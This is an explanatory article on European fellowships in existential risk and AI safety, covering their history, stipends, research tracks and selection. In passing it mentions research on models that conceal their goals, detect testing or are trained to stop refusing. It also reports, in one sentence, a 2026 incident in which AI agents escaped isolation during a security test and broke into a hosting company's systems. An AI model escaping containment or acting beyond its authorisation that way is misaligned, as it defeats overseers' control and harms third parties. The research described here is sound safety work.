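# Summer research programs on existential risk and AI safety in Europe

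## What the programs are and who runs them

A summer research program on existential risk pays a small group of people, most of them early in their careers, to spend two to three months on a research project advised by an experienced researcher. The main programs in Europe are the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, and the Pivotal Research Fellowship and LASR Labs, both in London. The oldest date from 2021, when student-founded groups in Cambridge and Switzerland ran their first rounds. Nearly all the research is now about artificial intelligence, and all three programs now also run in winter.

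An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Gilgallon (2021) defines it in almost the same words in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, a bulletin of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. A collapse from which civilization never recovered would therefore count even if some people lived through it, but a war that killed hundreds of millions might not if the survivors could rebuild. The wider class of worldwide disasters, whether or not humanity recovers, is called global catastrophic risk, and the Swiss program used that term for its subject. *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023), from Trinity College, Cambridge, lists extreme climate change, transformative AI, future pandemics and nuclear weapons as examples of existential risks.

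### How a fellowship differs from a course and from a job

A fellow receives a stipend, moves to the host city and works full time on one project until the program ends. A mentor, usually a researcher at another organization, advises on the content, and a research manager on the program's staff helps scope the project and keep it moving. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes both roles and the final requirements: a talk at a symposium and a written output, which can be anything from a policy brief to working code.

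"Residential" means that fellows attend in person, whether or not the program houses them. ERA doesn't provide or guarantee accommodation, though it set the stipend with rent in mind. It also lets the occasional fellow take part remotely.

Taught courses, unlike fellowships, follow a set syllabus. ARENA, a bootcamp in London for engineers who want to move into AI safety, lasts four to five weeks. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field, describes it as a place to learn the skills that research programs expect, and notes that the whole curriculum is public, so people without a place can work through it alone. A fellowship can't be followed alone in this way, because the research question is new each time and much of what the program provides is a particular mentor's attention.

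A fellowship is harder to distinguish from a job. GovAI, a research organization that studies the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how AI is built and used, pays its winter fellows, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* calls this pay a salary. GovAI also uses the title "Research Fellow" for experienced staff researchers on renewable two-year contracts. These staff researchers are hired to produce work that informs governments and companies, and to mentor others. Winter fellows, by contrast, stay for three months, pick a topic, and spend part of their time attending seminars, meeting people in the field and working out what to do next.

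Some programs use the fellowship as a long job trial. The Center on Long-Term Risk in London studies s-risks (risks of large-scale suffering in the long-term future). Its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* mainly sought people who were considering a move into s-risk research and wanted to test their fit or explore employment at the center. The center expected that, for many participants, learning would come before immediately valuable research during the eight weeks.

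### Cambridge: CERI and ERA

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) started in April 2021 as a project at the University of Cambridge. Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, founded its summer research fellowship during the pandemic, according to the college. By 2022 the fellowship lasted ten weeks and ended with a research symposium. *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (Aldred, 2022) collects the talks for the public. CERI also had an introductory course on existential risks, separate from the fellowship.

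By then CERI had come to include several projects. Students ran some of them on their own, but the fellowship also relied on full-time organizers. In December 2022 Shiralkar, posting as nandini (2022), wrote in *Announcing ERA* that the fellowship was separating from CERI. A new nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), took over the fellowship, and CERI went back to being a student group with local activities.

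The program changed its name because Shiralkar counted five groups with nearly the same acronym (CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI) and was tired of explaining which one this was. Chris Leong objected in the comments that dropping "Cambridge" would lose prestige, which mattered more than some confusion over names. Shiralkar answered that a name without a city would allow a similar program elsewhere, and that the first ERA round would still be called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship. Leong seems to have had a point, since the 2027 round is in Cambridge and its announcement, *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* (Reuben, 2026), still has the city in its title.

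That first ERA round ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2023 and included free accommodation. It brought 31 fellows to Cambridge and had seven research managers, a sizable staff for a program that had been part of a student initiative a year before. Trinity College, Cambridge quotes Shiralkar describing the program as a hub for a community of peers; publication was not the main aim.

### Switzerland to London: CHERI and Pivotal

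The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) also started in 2021. It began as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, according to EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*. Pivotal Research, as CHERI is now called, counts its summer 2024 fellowship as its fourth, so three rounds took place under the old name. The last ran in Geneva from July 3 to August 27, 2023. CHERI promoted the location that year and especially wanted fellows interested in governance, because it had close connections with policy organizations working on catastrophic risk.

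In 2024 CHERI renamed itself Pivotal Research, saying its work was no longer limited to Switzerland, and moved its summer fellowship from Switzerland to London, where it ran from July 1 to August 30. Naomi Nederlof, the director of CHERI, became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, CHERI's program director, and Tilman Räuker, who had been a research manager at ERA, became co-directors. The field is small enough that some of the same people work for different programs.

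A reader called Oscar asked why Pivotal Research would want to move from Switzerland to London. Oscar wrote that London offered more contacts and better access to mentors, but that a program there would closely resemble ERA or MATS, a large American program of the same kind, and that mainland Europe already had fewer fellowships. Pivotal largely agreed about both the advantages and the drawbacks. The main reason it gave for moving was that few people in Switzerland worked on catastrophic risk. Its experience suggested that a seasonal program does little to build such a community, because participants leave after two months. Access to mentors had little effect on the decision, since Pivotal expected most fellows to talk to their mentors online wherever the office was. In London, fellows would have company during the working day, above all at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office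 that several AI safety groups share.

The fellowship moved in 2024, but the organization did not. Still, none of the five programs in the table below now runs in Switzerland, though a smaller residential program might.

### LASR Labs, and the other LASR

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) was previously called AI Safety Hub Labs, and its notices still mentioned that name for some time after the change. The program dates from 2023 or earlier, and had five groups of participants that year. It was using the new name by October 2024, when Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs* advertised it to a mailing list for women in machine learning. Arcadia Impact runs the program, and LASR Labs gives Arcadia Impact's address for questions about visas.

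LASR Labs has a narrower focus than ERA, which accepts many kinds of output. It puts participants into teams of three or four, each with a supervisor (its word for a mentor), and expects every team to produce an academic-style paper by the end. All of the work is in technical AI safety, meaning research on how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to find out when they do not.

LASR Labs is unrelated to the UK government's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which has the same initials. The government announced that laboratory at a NATO cyber defense conference on November 25, 2024, seven weeks after Robertson's notice, so the fellowship had the initials first. Laboratory for AI Security Research's *LASR announced at NATO Cyber Defence Conference* (2024) names the partners as the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the company Plexal, and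 presents the laboratory as part of Britain's defense against cyberattack. The two are easier to confuse because the laboratory also supports new researchers, according to Laboratory for AI Security Research's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, and because several LASR Labs supervisors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a separate state body that tests advanced AI.

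### Universities and effective altruism

ERA, a nonprofit that selects and pays its own fellows, runs the ERA fellowship. It is separate from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which was established in 2012 as part of the University of Cambridge and does its own research. University centers matter to the programs mainly because mentors work there. ERA draws its mentors from academia, industry and government, and recent supervisors at LASR Labs include a researcher at the University of Cambridge.

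CERI was closer to the university than ERA is. EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* describes it as a network of Cambridge academics and students. ERA still has some goodwill at the university, and C2D3, a Cambridge center for data science, advertised its summer 2026 round in a notice titled *ERA*. But a student who wants to join ERA in winter has to arrange a break from their degree, which suggests that the fellowship operates well outside the university.

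The programs have stronger ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its members are longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously, which gives them a strong reason to care about extinction. CHERI grew out of the movement's Swiss branch. The Cambridge fellowship relied on grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with close links to the movement. The Center on Long-Term Risk still calls itself a "longtermist EA organization."

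Other programs now say less about effective altruism. ERA's answers to applicants and GovAI's description of its winter fellowship don't mention it, and both invite people from a wide range of backgrounds. It is hard to tell how much this reflects a change in who takes part and how much a change in how the programs present themselves. ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs still announce their rounds on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

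### The latest rounds compared

GovAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk are primarily research organizations, and each also runs a fellowship. Their fellows get most of their guidance from the organization's own researchers or people close to them. ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs bring in mentors from outside.

The table shows each program's most recent round with full public terms, as of early December 2026. Programs have chosen or are choosing fellows for the winter 2027 rounds, which have not begun.

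| Program | Place | Dates | Weeks | Cohort | Stipend | Subjects | Individual or team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | Cambridge | January 18 to March 26, 2027 | 10 | About 30–35 | £10,000 | Technical AI safety, AI governance, technical AI governance | Individual admission; team projects possible |
| Pivotal Research | London | June 29 to August 28, 2026 | 9 | About 25 | £6,000 or £8,000 | AI safety, both technical and governance | Mostly individual |
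| LASR Labs | London | January 11 to April 9, 2027 | 13 | Not stated | £15,000 | Technical AI safety | Teams of 3–4 |
| GovAI (Research Track) | London | January 18 to April 9, 2027 | 12 | Not stated | £12,000 | AI governance | Individual |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | London | From June 29, 2026 | 8 | Not stated | £4,925 a month | S-risks, mainly through experiments on AI models | Individual, or joining a staff project |

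Technical AI governance, one of ERA's three streams, is technical work that lets rules be checked and enforced, such as measuring computing power or auditing a model.

Pivotal's row will soon be out of date, because Pivotal Research promises 15 or more weeks of funded, full-time research in London for its next round, which starts on January 18, 2027. The summer 2026 round had a core of nine weeks, after which strong projects could get up to six more months of funding (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). With a core of 15 weeks, Pivotal would go from the second shortest of the five programs to the longest.

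The stipends differ less per week than in total. ERA and GovAI both pay £1,000 a week, while LASR Labs and the Center on Long-Term Risk each pay about £1,150. Pivotal's summer stipend comes to between £670 and £890 a week, but Pivotal also helps with housing. *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025) lists about £2,000 toward accommodation and travel for the previous round, and the same sum now would raise the weekly figure to between £890 and £1,110. LASR Labs' winter stipend is more than a third higher than the £11,000 it offered for the same 13 weeks in the summer of 2026, which was also what it paid in 2024.

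Cohort sizes differ more, and the source of mentors probably explains much of the difference. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* reports 13 offers in 2023 and 10 in 2024, but tells applicants to expect two to four, possibly none, because its staff had little time to mentor. A program that recruits mentors from the whole field can take more fellows before it runs short of mentors. Pivotal Research had 15 fellows in 2024 and about 25 in the summer of 2026. ERA had 31 in 2023. It now runs two rounds a year and, if the summer cohorts are of similar size, plans for roughly the same number in each round in 2027.

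The winter rounds are fairly new. Pivotal Research held its fifth fellowship from February to April 2025 and another in the same months of 2026, the dates listed in Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*. LASR Labs had a spring cohort in 2025. Each program has also kept its summer round. In 2026, ERA's ran from July 6 to September 11 and LASR Labs' from July 20 to October 16. GovAI also takes fellows twice a year, and its next summer round is set for June 7 to August 27, 2027, in London and Washington. Only the Center on Long-Term Risk still runs a single round, in summer, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship*.

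A second round in winter adds places, and it also suits different people. More than 60 percent of CERI's fellows in 2022 were undergraduates, by nandini's count, and an eight- or ten-week program in July and August fits into a university vacation. For a program that starts in mid-January, students have to interrupt their studies and employees have to take leave, as ERA tells applicants. The winter rounds therefore suit people who are between jobs or ready to change careers better than they suit the students for whom the first programs were built.

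## From all existential risks to technical and governance work on AI

CERI's 2022 summer fellowship in Cambridge covered several existential risks, including AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons. CERI expected about ten fellows to choose AI, and offered them mentors in both governance and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend. The 2023 round was just as broad. ERA supported technical, philosophical and policy projects that aimed to reduce existential risk, and five of that summer's fellows worked on climate change.

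One 2022 project dealt with DNA synthesis. Companies make DNA to order, and laboratories can increasingly make their own on benchtop machines. Cheaper DNA speeds up work on vaccines and drugs, but it could also let someone rebuild an eliminated virus such as smallpox, or a modified version of it. Suppliers have guidance on screening orders for dangerous sequences. Fellows Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney asked whether that guidance was technically feasible. Lalitha Sundaram of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) mentored them.

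Pálya and Delaney reviewed the screening methods in use and under development, and compared two kinds. List-based screening checks an order against known dangerous sequences. It is simple, but a customer might alter a sequence enough to avoid a match while keeping its function. Functional prediction uses machine learning to estimate what a sequence does, so in principle it can catch dangerous sequences that aren't on any list, but its predictions may be wrong. Newer assembly techniques are a challenge for both methods because they let a customer join fragments only about 50 base pairs long. When CSER described the project, the pair had written a policy briefing and were preparing an academic review paper.

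Some projects on other subjects already involved AI. Pálya and Delaney had to assess a machine-learning method to answer a question about pandemics, and Peter Rautenbach studied machine learning in nuclear command. CSER also describes Catherine Brewer, who used past changes in state surveillance to predict how AI might change it over the next 15 years. She then looked at whether better technology could reduce the usual trade-off between privacy and other values.

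### ERA's turn to AI in 2024

In 2024 ERA accepted only AI projects. In a note at the bottom of its call for applications, ERA said it wanted to concentrate on "an increasingly capable emerging technology" and referred people with other interests to a fellowship at the University of Chicago. Moritz, a former research manager for AI governance at ERA and briefly its associate director, asked in the comments what had changed, since AI had already fit that description in 2023.

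ERA cited its location as one reason to focus on AI. It was working with two Cambridge groups that study AI, the Krueger AI Safety Lab and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and shared its office building with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. These connections made it easier to find mentors and research managers who knew about AI. But ERA gave more weight to its alumni's careers. Four of the six alumni stories on its website were about people who had continued working on AI safety. ERA took this as a sign that a newcomer could achieve more in AI organizations than in long-established fields such as nuclear weapons or climate change.

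Moritz replied that the Leverhulme Centre had been in Cambridge for years and that ERA had, as far as Moritz knew, always used the same office. CSER was also nearby, and by the same logic its presence would be a reason for a broad program. A second former staff member, who had been a climate fellow and then the research manager for climate, thought London probably had more AI governance talent than Cambridge. Cambridge's advantage over other places was a habit of collaboration across subjects.

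The critics were right on this point. Local expertise explains why ERA could run a good AI program, but it doesn't justify dropping the other existential risks. The argument from local expertise looks even weaker now that ERA's mentors come from organizations in several cities and talk to fellows on a weekly call.

The alumni record is also weak evidence. If half of all past fellows had worked on AI, six alumni picked at random would include four or more AI fellows about a third of the time, and ERA presumably picked its six for their good stories rather than at random. Moritz added that there had been many more AI fellows, that they had been more senior on average, some with several years of work experience, and that AI jobs had multiplied in the meantime. The former climate manager could count only seven climate fellows in the program's history. Five had taken part only the summer before,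 and only about three of those five had since been available for work for more than three months.

ERA's application process may have caused some of the difference in seniority. ERA explained in 2023 that each research manager shaped that year's process for one subject, so the standard for admission could easily have differed between AI and climate. Moritz suspected that such uneven recruitment made the groups hard to compare.

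The climate manager also reported, without naming the subject, that 75 percent of the 2022 fellows in one of the other subjects had since gone into work on AI risk or had offers of PhD places in it. That may be only a handful of people, but the report is consistent with individual cases. Delaney, for example, who is listed in ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, had worked on DNA screening and later joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A program for all existential risks could evidently supply people to AI safety, which also meant that it wasn't keeping all of them in the subjects it had recruited them for.

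AI safety had more jobs for talented junior people than other work on existential risk, which gave a fellowship meant to start careers a reason to focus on it. This was a better argument for the switch than the two ERA led with, and the climate manager made it more clearly than ERA did. But the manager doubted that it settled the matter. The AI fellows might have found such jobs anyway, as a few rejected applicants apparently had, or the next candidate for each job might have been only slightly worse. Fellows in other subjects often arrived with weaker ties to existential risk, so the program may have made more difference to them, though with less predictable results. On balance, the manager leaned toward thinking the switch was right, but without much confidence.

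This last disagreement is the important one, and nobody in the exchange had the figures to resolve it. ERA would have needed to know what happened to comparable applicants it turned away, in AI and in the other subjects. The plentiful openings make the decision defensible, but they don't show that an AI place did more good than a climate place.

Another commenter suggested CHERI, the Swiss program, to people with non-AI projects. But by the summer of 2025, all four fields at Pivotal, CHERI's successor, concerned AI. People who want a summer program on existential risks in general now have to look outside the European group. Stanford offered full-time projects of this kind in 2026.

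### What the programs cover now

ERA divides its fellows into three tracks of typically 8 to 12 people. The technical track covers tests of what models can do, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), robustness, alignment, and ways to oversee systems whose goals may differ from their operators'. The governance track covers regulation, AI companies' safety policies, and agreements between countries. ERA's *About the Fellowship* justifies the third track, technical AI governance, on the grounds that a government can't enforce a rule about AI if it can't measure what a system does or check a developer's claims.

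ERA's recent cohorts have been fairly balanced across research areas. *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists nine people in technical safety, ten in technical governance and seven in governance, and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, for the next round, lists seven, eight and nine.

The boundaries between tracks are loose, though. The summer 2026 technical governance group included Mia Baker, who worked on labor policy for the United Kingdom, and Prakriti Bandhan, a lawyer writing guidance on how much risk is acceptable under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Zoe Tzifa-Kratira, also in this group, was testing how well models conceal their goals, a project that would have fitted just as well under technical safety. Perhaps three or four of the eight projects would help check or enforce a rule.

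Many titles from that summer reflect how far AI agents have come since 2022, when fellows mostly worked on what such systems might do one day. Cath Ge-Wang designed tests based on recent incidents in which people lost control of AI systems, and Bella Willhite asked who should be informed when an agent fails at one company. Reuben, announcing the next round, cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during a security test, reached the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

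Pivotal (2025) named four fields: technical AI safety, AI governance and policy, technical AI governance, and the overlap of AI and biology. The first three are the same as ERA's tracks. The fourth kept some biology in Pivotal's main fellowship after ERA had dropped it.

LASR Labs has no governance track. It requires every project to address a concrete threat model, meaning a specific account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Recent topics include evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, and "model organisms," which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. Some teams study only a model's outputs, while others examine its internal workings.

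GovAI divides its fellowship differently, into a research track and an applied track. Research fellows choose their own project, while applied fellows take on one proposed by GovAI or a partner organization. The UK AI Security Institute was among the organizations that submitted projects in summer 2026. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* gives examples of past work that are unlike the projects at ERA or LASR Labs: organizing a series of events, developing a brand strategy for an AI safety organization, designing a training program for policymakers and building internal software. GovAI reasons that the field is short of operations and communications staff, program managers and people who can talk to governments. A three-month research project would be poor preparation for most of those jobs.

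The Center on Long-Term Risk aims to prevent extreme suffering and has moved toward experiments on AI models to do so. In 2025 it said it was shifting its priorities toward three questions: how models acquire different personalities, how they behave in long interactions with rivals, and whether AI can help with research on strategy. By 2026 its focus had narrowed, and it mainly wanted fellows to find out when a model's persona develops traits such as spitefulness, sadism or a wish to punish, because an AI with such traits might have a motive to cause suffering.

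Two smaller topics remained open to applicants in 2026. One was "safe Pareto improvements," which are changes to how AIs bargain that reduce the damage from conflict without altering anyone's bargaining position. For example, two AIs in a dispute might agree in advance to settle it by a lottery whose odds match each side's chance of winning a fight, which avoids the fight without worsening either side's prospects. The other topic was the broad strategy of reducing suffering risks, including how well-meant interventions can backfire. The center expected to take at most one fellow for that topic. Its range has therefore narrowed too, but from strategy toward experiments rather than from many risks to one.

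### A technical project: missing features in sparse autoencoders

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which a LASR Labs team produced in a few months, tests a popular method for finding out what a language model represents internally. Joseph Bloom of the nonprofit Decode Research supervised the team, according to LASR Labs' shorter summary of the paper, also titled *A is for Absorption*.

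At each step, a language model holds its information about a piece of text in a long list of numbers, its activations. Concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, but there are more concepts than numbers, so the directions overlap and are hard to read off. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$$

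where $a$ is the activation, $\hat{a}$ is the network's reconstruction of it, and $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $f$ is a "latent." Training pushes the network to reconstruct $a$ accurately while keeping as few latents active as possible. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one recognizable concept, so that they could watch a latent for deception, say, and know when the model was being deceptive.

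Chanin and colleagues investigated whether a latent that appears to track a concept activates every time the concept is present. It can fail to when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a faithful autoencoder would activate one latent for the word and another for the letter. But the autoencoder can achieve an equally good reconstruction with one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and leaving the letter's latent inactive. The researchers called this "feature absorption."

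They first produced it in a toy setting. They created four artificial features at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million examples. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then changed the data so that feature 1 appeared only when feature 0 was present. With this data, the latent for feature 0 fired only if feature 1 was absent, and the latent for feature 1 represented the two features combined.

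Absorption happens because training penalizes the sum of the latents' activations. If each latent's direction has length one, two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty whenever both features appear. A single latent pointing along the combined direction needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, to give the same result. Since feature 1 never appears alone in this setting, the autoencoder loses nothing by merging the two. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the training loss in such a hierarchy.

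The team next studied a real model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, using a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already released for it. They gave the model a few words with their first letters and had it supply the first letter of another word. This task is useful because the right answer is always known. For comparison, the team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labeled examples to read the first letter from the model's activations. None of the autoencoders' latents did as well as the probes.

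One latent looked very much like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 means no false alarms and no misses). But it did not activate on "short," while a latent specific to that word activated strongly. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as well aligned with the S direction as the S latent, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much along that direction.

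The team tested whether the model used this information by setting the word latent to zero, which sharply lowered the correct letter's score relative to the other letters. When they first removed only the S component from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The information about the first letter had therefore moved into the latent for "short," so someone looking at the S latent would miss it.

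For a wider test, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate as the number of words where one other latent had clearly taken over the letter's role, divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, including some they trained themselves on two other families of models. Autoencoders with more latents, or with fewer active at once, had higher rates. Adjusting those settings therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

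The rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out cases where several latents share the role or where the main latent fires only weakly. It also can't be applied to the model's last layers, because the information about the letter has moved elsewhere by then. The team tested only first letters, so the work doesn't directly show that a latent for deception would miss cases. But the cause is general enough to make that likely, since particular kinds of deception imply deception just as "short" implies S. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *A is for Absorption* for its 2025 meeting.

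Technical work at ERA can also aim to build safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which an ERA fellow worked on, concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can train the refusals away. The project instead filtered the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, so that the model would not acquire dangerous knowledge that a user could later unlock. The resulting safeguards resisted tampering.

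The fellow credited ERA with a "big counterfactual impact" on the project, according to ERA's page of alumni outcomes. The details are more modest. Advice from a research manager, visiting speakers and other fellows persuaded the fellow to show the work to people at leading AI companies. This is real help, and a program with good contacts is well placed to give it, but it had more to do with how the results reached their audience than with how the team found them.

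### Projects in governance and technical governance

Governance projects usually go from a question to recommendations and rarely end in a measurement. In a 2022 project on nuclear command, Rautenbach asked whether technical flaws in machine learning could make nuclear war more likely as states build it into early-warning systems and other tools that support decisions in a crisis. Nuclear command is highly classified, so he combined published work on the theory of nuclear risk with published research on AI safety. Haydn Belfield of CSER was his mentor.

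Rautenbach concluded that machine learning could worsen the old problem of false alarms in nuclear security, in a way that is hard to notice. A state may adopt the technology because it is fast and seems free of human bias, and its operators may then trust it too much. He recommended that states update their nuclear policies to account for these dangers, fund more research, and train operators to understand the system's limits. The project doesn't estimate how often such failures would happen, and a fellow probably couldn't, because the systems are classified.

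A year later Claire Dennis, who came to ERA with a master's degree in public affairs, studied what the United Nations could do about foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that companies use to build other products. She wrote *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* with people at UN University (the UN's research body) and the Simon Institute. The collaborators on such a report matter almost as much as the argument, because they help a newcomer's proposal reach the people it is meant for. Dennis later co-authored a paper on international frameworks for AI governance and worked at GovAI.

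In technical AI governance, fellows typically look for physical or computational facts on which a rule could depend. For example, Joshua Obayomi, a student of computer science and mathematics at the University of Warwick, studied at ERA in summer 2026 whether reinforcement learning makes it cheaper to spread the training of an AI model across many sites.

The answer matters for any agreement to limit AI training. Inspectors could look for large clusters of chips, which use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Developers could avoid detection by splitting the work among many small sites, but the sites must ordinarily exchange enormous amounts of data to stay synchronized, which is slow and expensive. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Separate sites can make those attempts without much communication. If reinforcement learning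 makes up a large share of training, hiding a training run might become easier, and a rule that covers only large clusters would miss more runs. If the reduction in communication turns out to be small, inspectors could keep looking for large clusters for longer.

Others in this track have worked more directly on hardware or a model's parameters. Harper Gibbs studied how to verify what chips are doing when they run a trained model and move part of its working memory elsewhere. Deeksha Dangwal looked for ways to detect that someone has trained a model to stop refusing requests. In an earlier cohort, Alejandro Ortega evaluated mechanisms that would let an AI chip destroy itself, a project listed in ERA's *Our Fellows*. Such a mechanism could help enforce rules on chips that have already left the country, but it would also give attackers a new target.

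### The return of biology

Biology returned in 2026, two years after ERA dropped it, with its own fellowships. Pivotal (2026) scheduled its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship in London from August 3 to October 2 and planned for at least 20 fellows. Pivotal defines biodefense as the part of biosecurity concerned with systems that protect people once prevention has failed. Possible project topics included outbreak detection, protective equipment design, and "mirror life," hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones.

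In a longer post, Pivotal begins its case for the program with engineered pathogens. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a biosecurity specialist whom Pivotal cites, attributes more than 99 percent of existential risk from biology to engineered threats, because evolution selects for fitness rather than for killing everyone, and humanity has survived natural diseases for hundreds of thousands of years. He expects most of that risk to come from groups other than states, since AI closes their skill gap fastest. In a trial by the AI company Anthropic, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on plans for acquiring a bioweapon as people with only the internet. Newer models have far surpassed Opus 4.

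Screening DNA orders, the subject of the 2022 project, still helps, but prevention fails if even one attacker succeeds. Pivotal argued for working on defense instead because there are countless possible pathogens but only a few ways into the human body: people inhale them, swallow them or absorb them through the skin. Respirators, clean indoor air, general-purpose detection and quick development of medicines could therefore protect people from a pathogen that nobody had predicted. Much of the equipment already exists, but making and distributing enough of it in a crisis is harder, so Pivotal wanted both researchers and people who could run projects.

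Pivotal also argues that the field is tiny. It cites an estimate by Chris Bakerlee that about 160 people work full time on existential risk from biology, and thinks that fewer than 30 of them work on this kind of layered defense, so a cohort of 20 would be a large addition. Pivotal admits that there may not be enough senior people to mentor later cohorts. It named 17 mentors for the first round, which is already a large number for such a small field.

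Pivotal's other doubt is about timing. Pivotal expects AI to help attackers before it helps defenders, and puts the dangerous period in the next 3 to 15 years. If AI gives defensive researchers a substantial advantage first, the work is less urgent than Pivotal believes. The argument about routes into the body would still hold, because it depends on anatomy rather than on forecasts about AI.

ERA returned to biology in partnership with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub and tied the subject closely to AI. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* described an eight-week program on biological risks that advances in AI make worse. The summer 2026 round was scheduled to last ten weeks from July 6, the day ERA's AI fellowship began. EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026), a listing by an engineering biology consortium, invited applications from people in policy, the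 life sciences, public health and machine learning, and mentioned social events with the AI fellows. The 2022 DNA project, which compared lists and machine learning, would fit this program almost unchanged.

American programs have moved the same way. At MATS, the large American fellowship, Cohen offers to mentor projects that apply AI to detecting biological threats, measuring how much AI helps attackers, and designing medicines faster (*Byron Cohen*). Nuclear weapons and climate change have not returned in a comparable way. None of the five programs in London and Cambridge lists either as a track, and a fellow who wants to study them now probably needs a question that also involves AI, as Rautenbach's did.

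### Mixed and single-subject cohorts

Although ERA has narrowed what participants study, it still tells applicants that having technical and governance researchers together can "substantially accelerate" their work. Reuben argues that too little effort has gone into training people who can handle both kinds of question. This is plausible because a lawyer drafting a rule on incident reports needs to know what a developer can detect, and an engineer designing a way to inspect chips needs to know what an inspector could legally demand.

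The winter 2026 cohort had a wide mix of backgrounds, although all its fellows worked on AI. It included a physicist who had spent ten years as an investigative journalist, a practicing doctor interested in whether AI models are aware of themselves, and a financial lawyer who wanted to apply lessons from banking regulation to AI. Some of what the critics feared losing in 2024 therefore remains, but fellows no longer have colleagues whose whole project concerns another risk. The former climate manager recalled that many fellows valued such colleagues, and that events on subjects other than AI drew people from every group.

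But a broad cohort leaves each fellow with fewer colleagues in the same field. A climate fellow in 2023 could discuss the details of a project with only four others, and the program needed a manager and mentors who knew the subject. In a cohort where everyone works on technical AI safety, most people can read each other's code and spot an error in an experiment. LASR Labs relies on this for its team papers, and argues that a full-time team can be more rigorous than a fellow working alone. The absorption project, which had four lead authors, supports this claim, but it is only one example. Pivotal also chose a single subject for its biodefense cohort, but held it in the same London office as its AI fellowship, and the two overlapped for about four weeks in August.

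Most of the evidence about which arrangement works better is people's impressions and the programs' own descriptions. Comparing ERA before and after 2024 can't show which works better, because the AI safety job market was growing at the same time and the fellows' seniority differed by subject. A fair test would compare fellows with similar experience from mixed and single-subject cohorts, and follow up applicants who narrowly missed a place in each. The two fellowships that ran side by side in Cambridge in summer 2026 come closest to a natural comparison, since they shared a city, a length and some organizers. But any difference between them could come from the job market in biology as easily as from the mix of people.

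## How applicants are chosen and when applying is worth the time

Applicants to ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs start with a written form and finish with a live interview. In between, ERA holds an extra interview, Pivotal sets a task linked to the applicant's chosen mentor, and LASR Labs gives a programming test. None of the three requires a particular degree. Pivotal's fellows have ranged from an 18-year-old computer science student to a software engineer with 20 years of experience, according to Häberli and Tilman. ERA's only formal requirement is that fellows be at least 18.

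### Essays, tasks and tests

ERA's application form is mostly short essay questions and should take about two hours. For the winter 2027 round, ERA planned to interview roughly the top 20 percent of applicants in late September, then invite those it was most excited about to a shorter interview in early October. It contacts references only at that last step. Applicants don't have to name a mentor, because ERA matches fellows with mentors after making offers.

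*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes a successful application to ERA the previous winter. In the first interview, applicants saw a prompt on the screen and had 30 seconds to think and five minutes to record an answer, with one chance to redo it. The second was an hour with an interviewer, who asked abstract questions that required a solid grasp of AI safety and existential risk. The whole application took yeedrag three and a half hours, and yeedrag liked ERA's process best among the seven programs they applied to that year.

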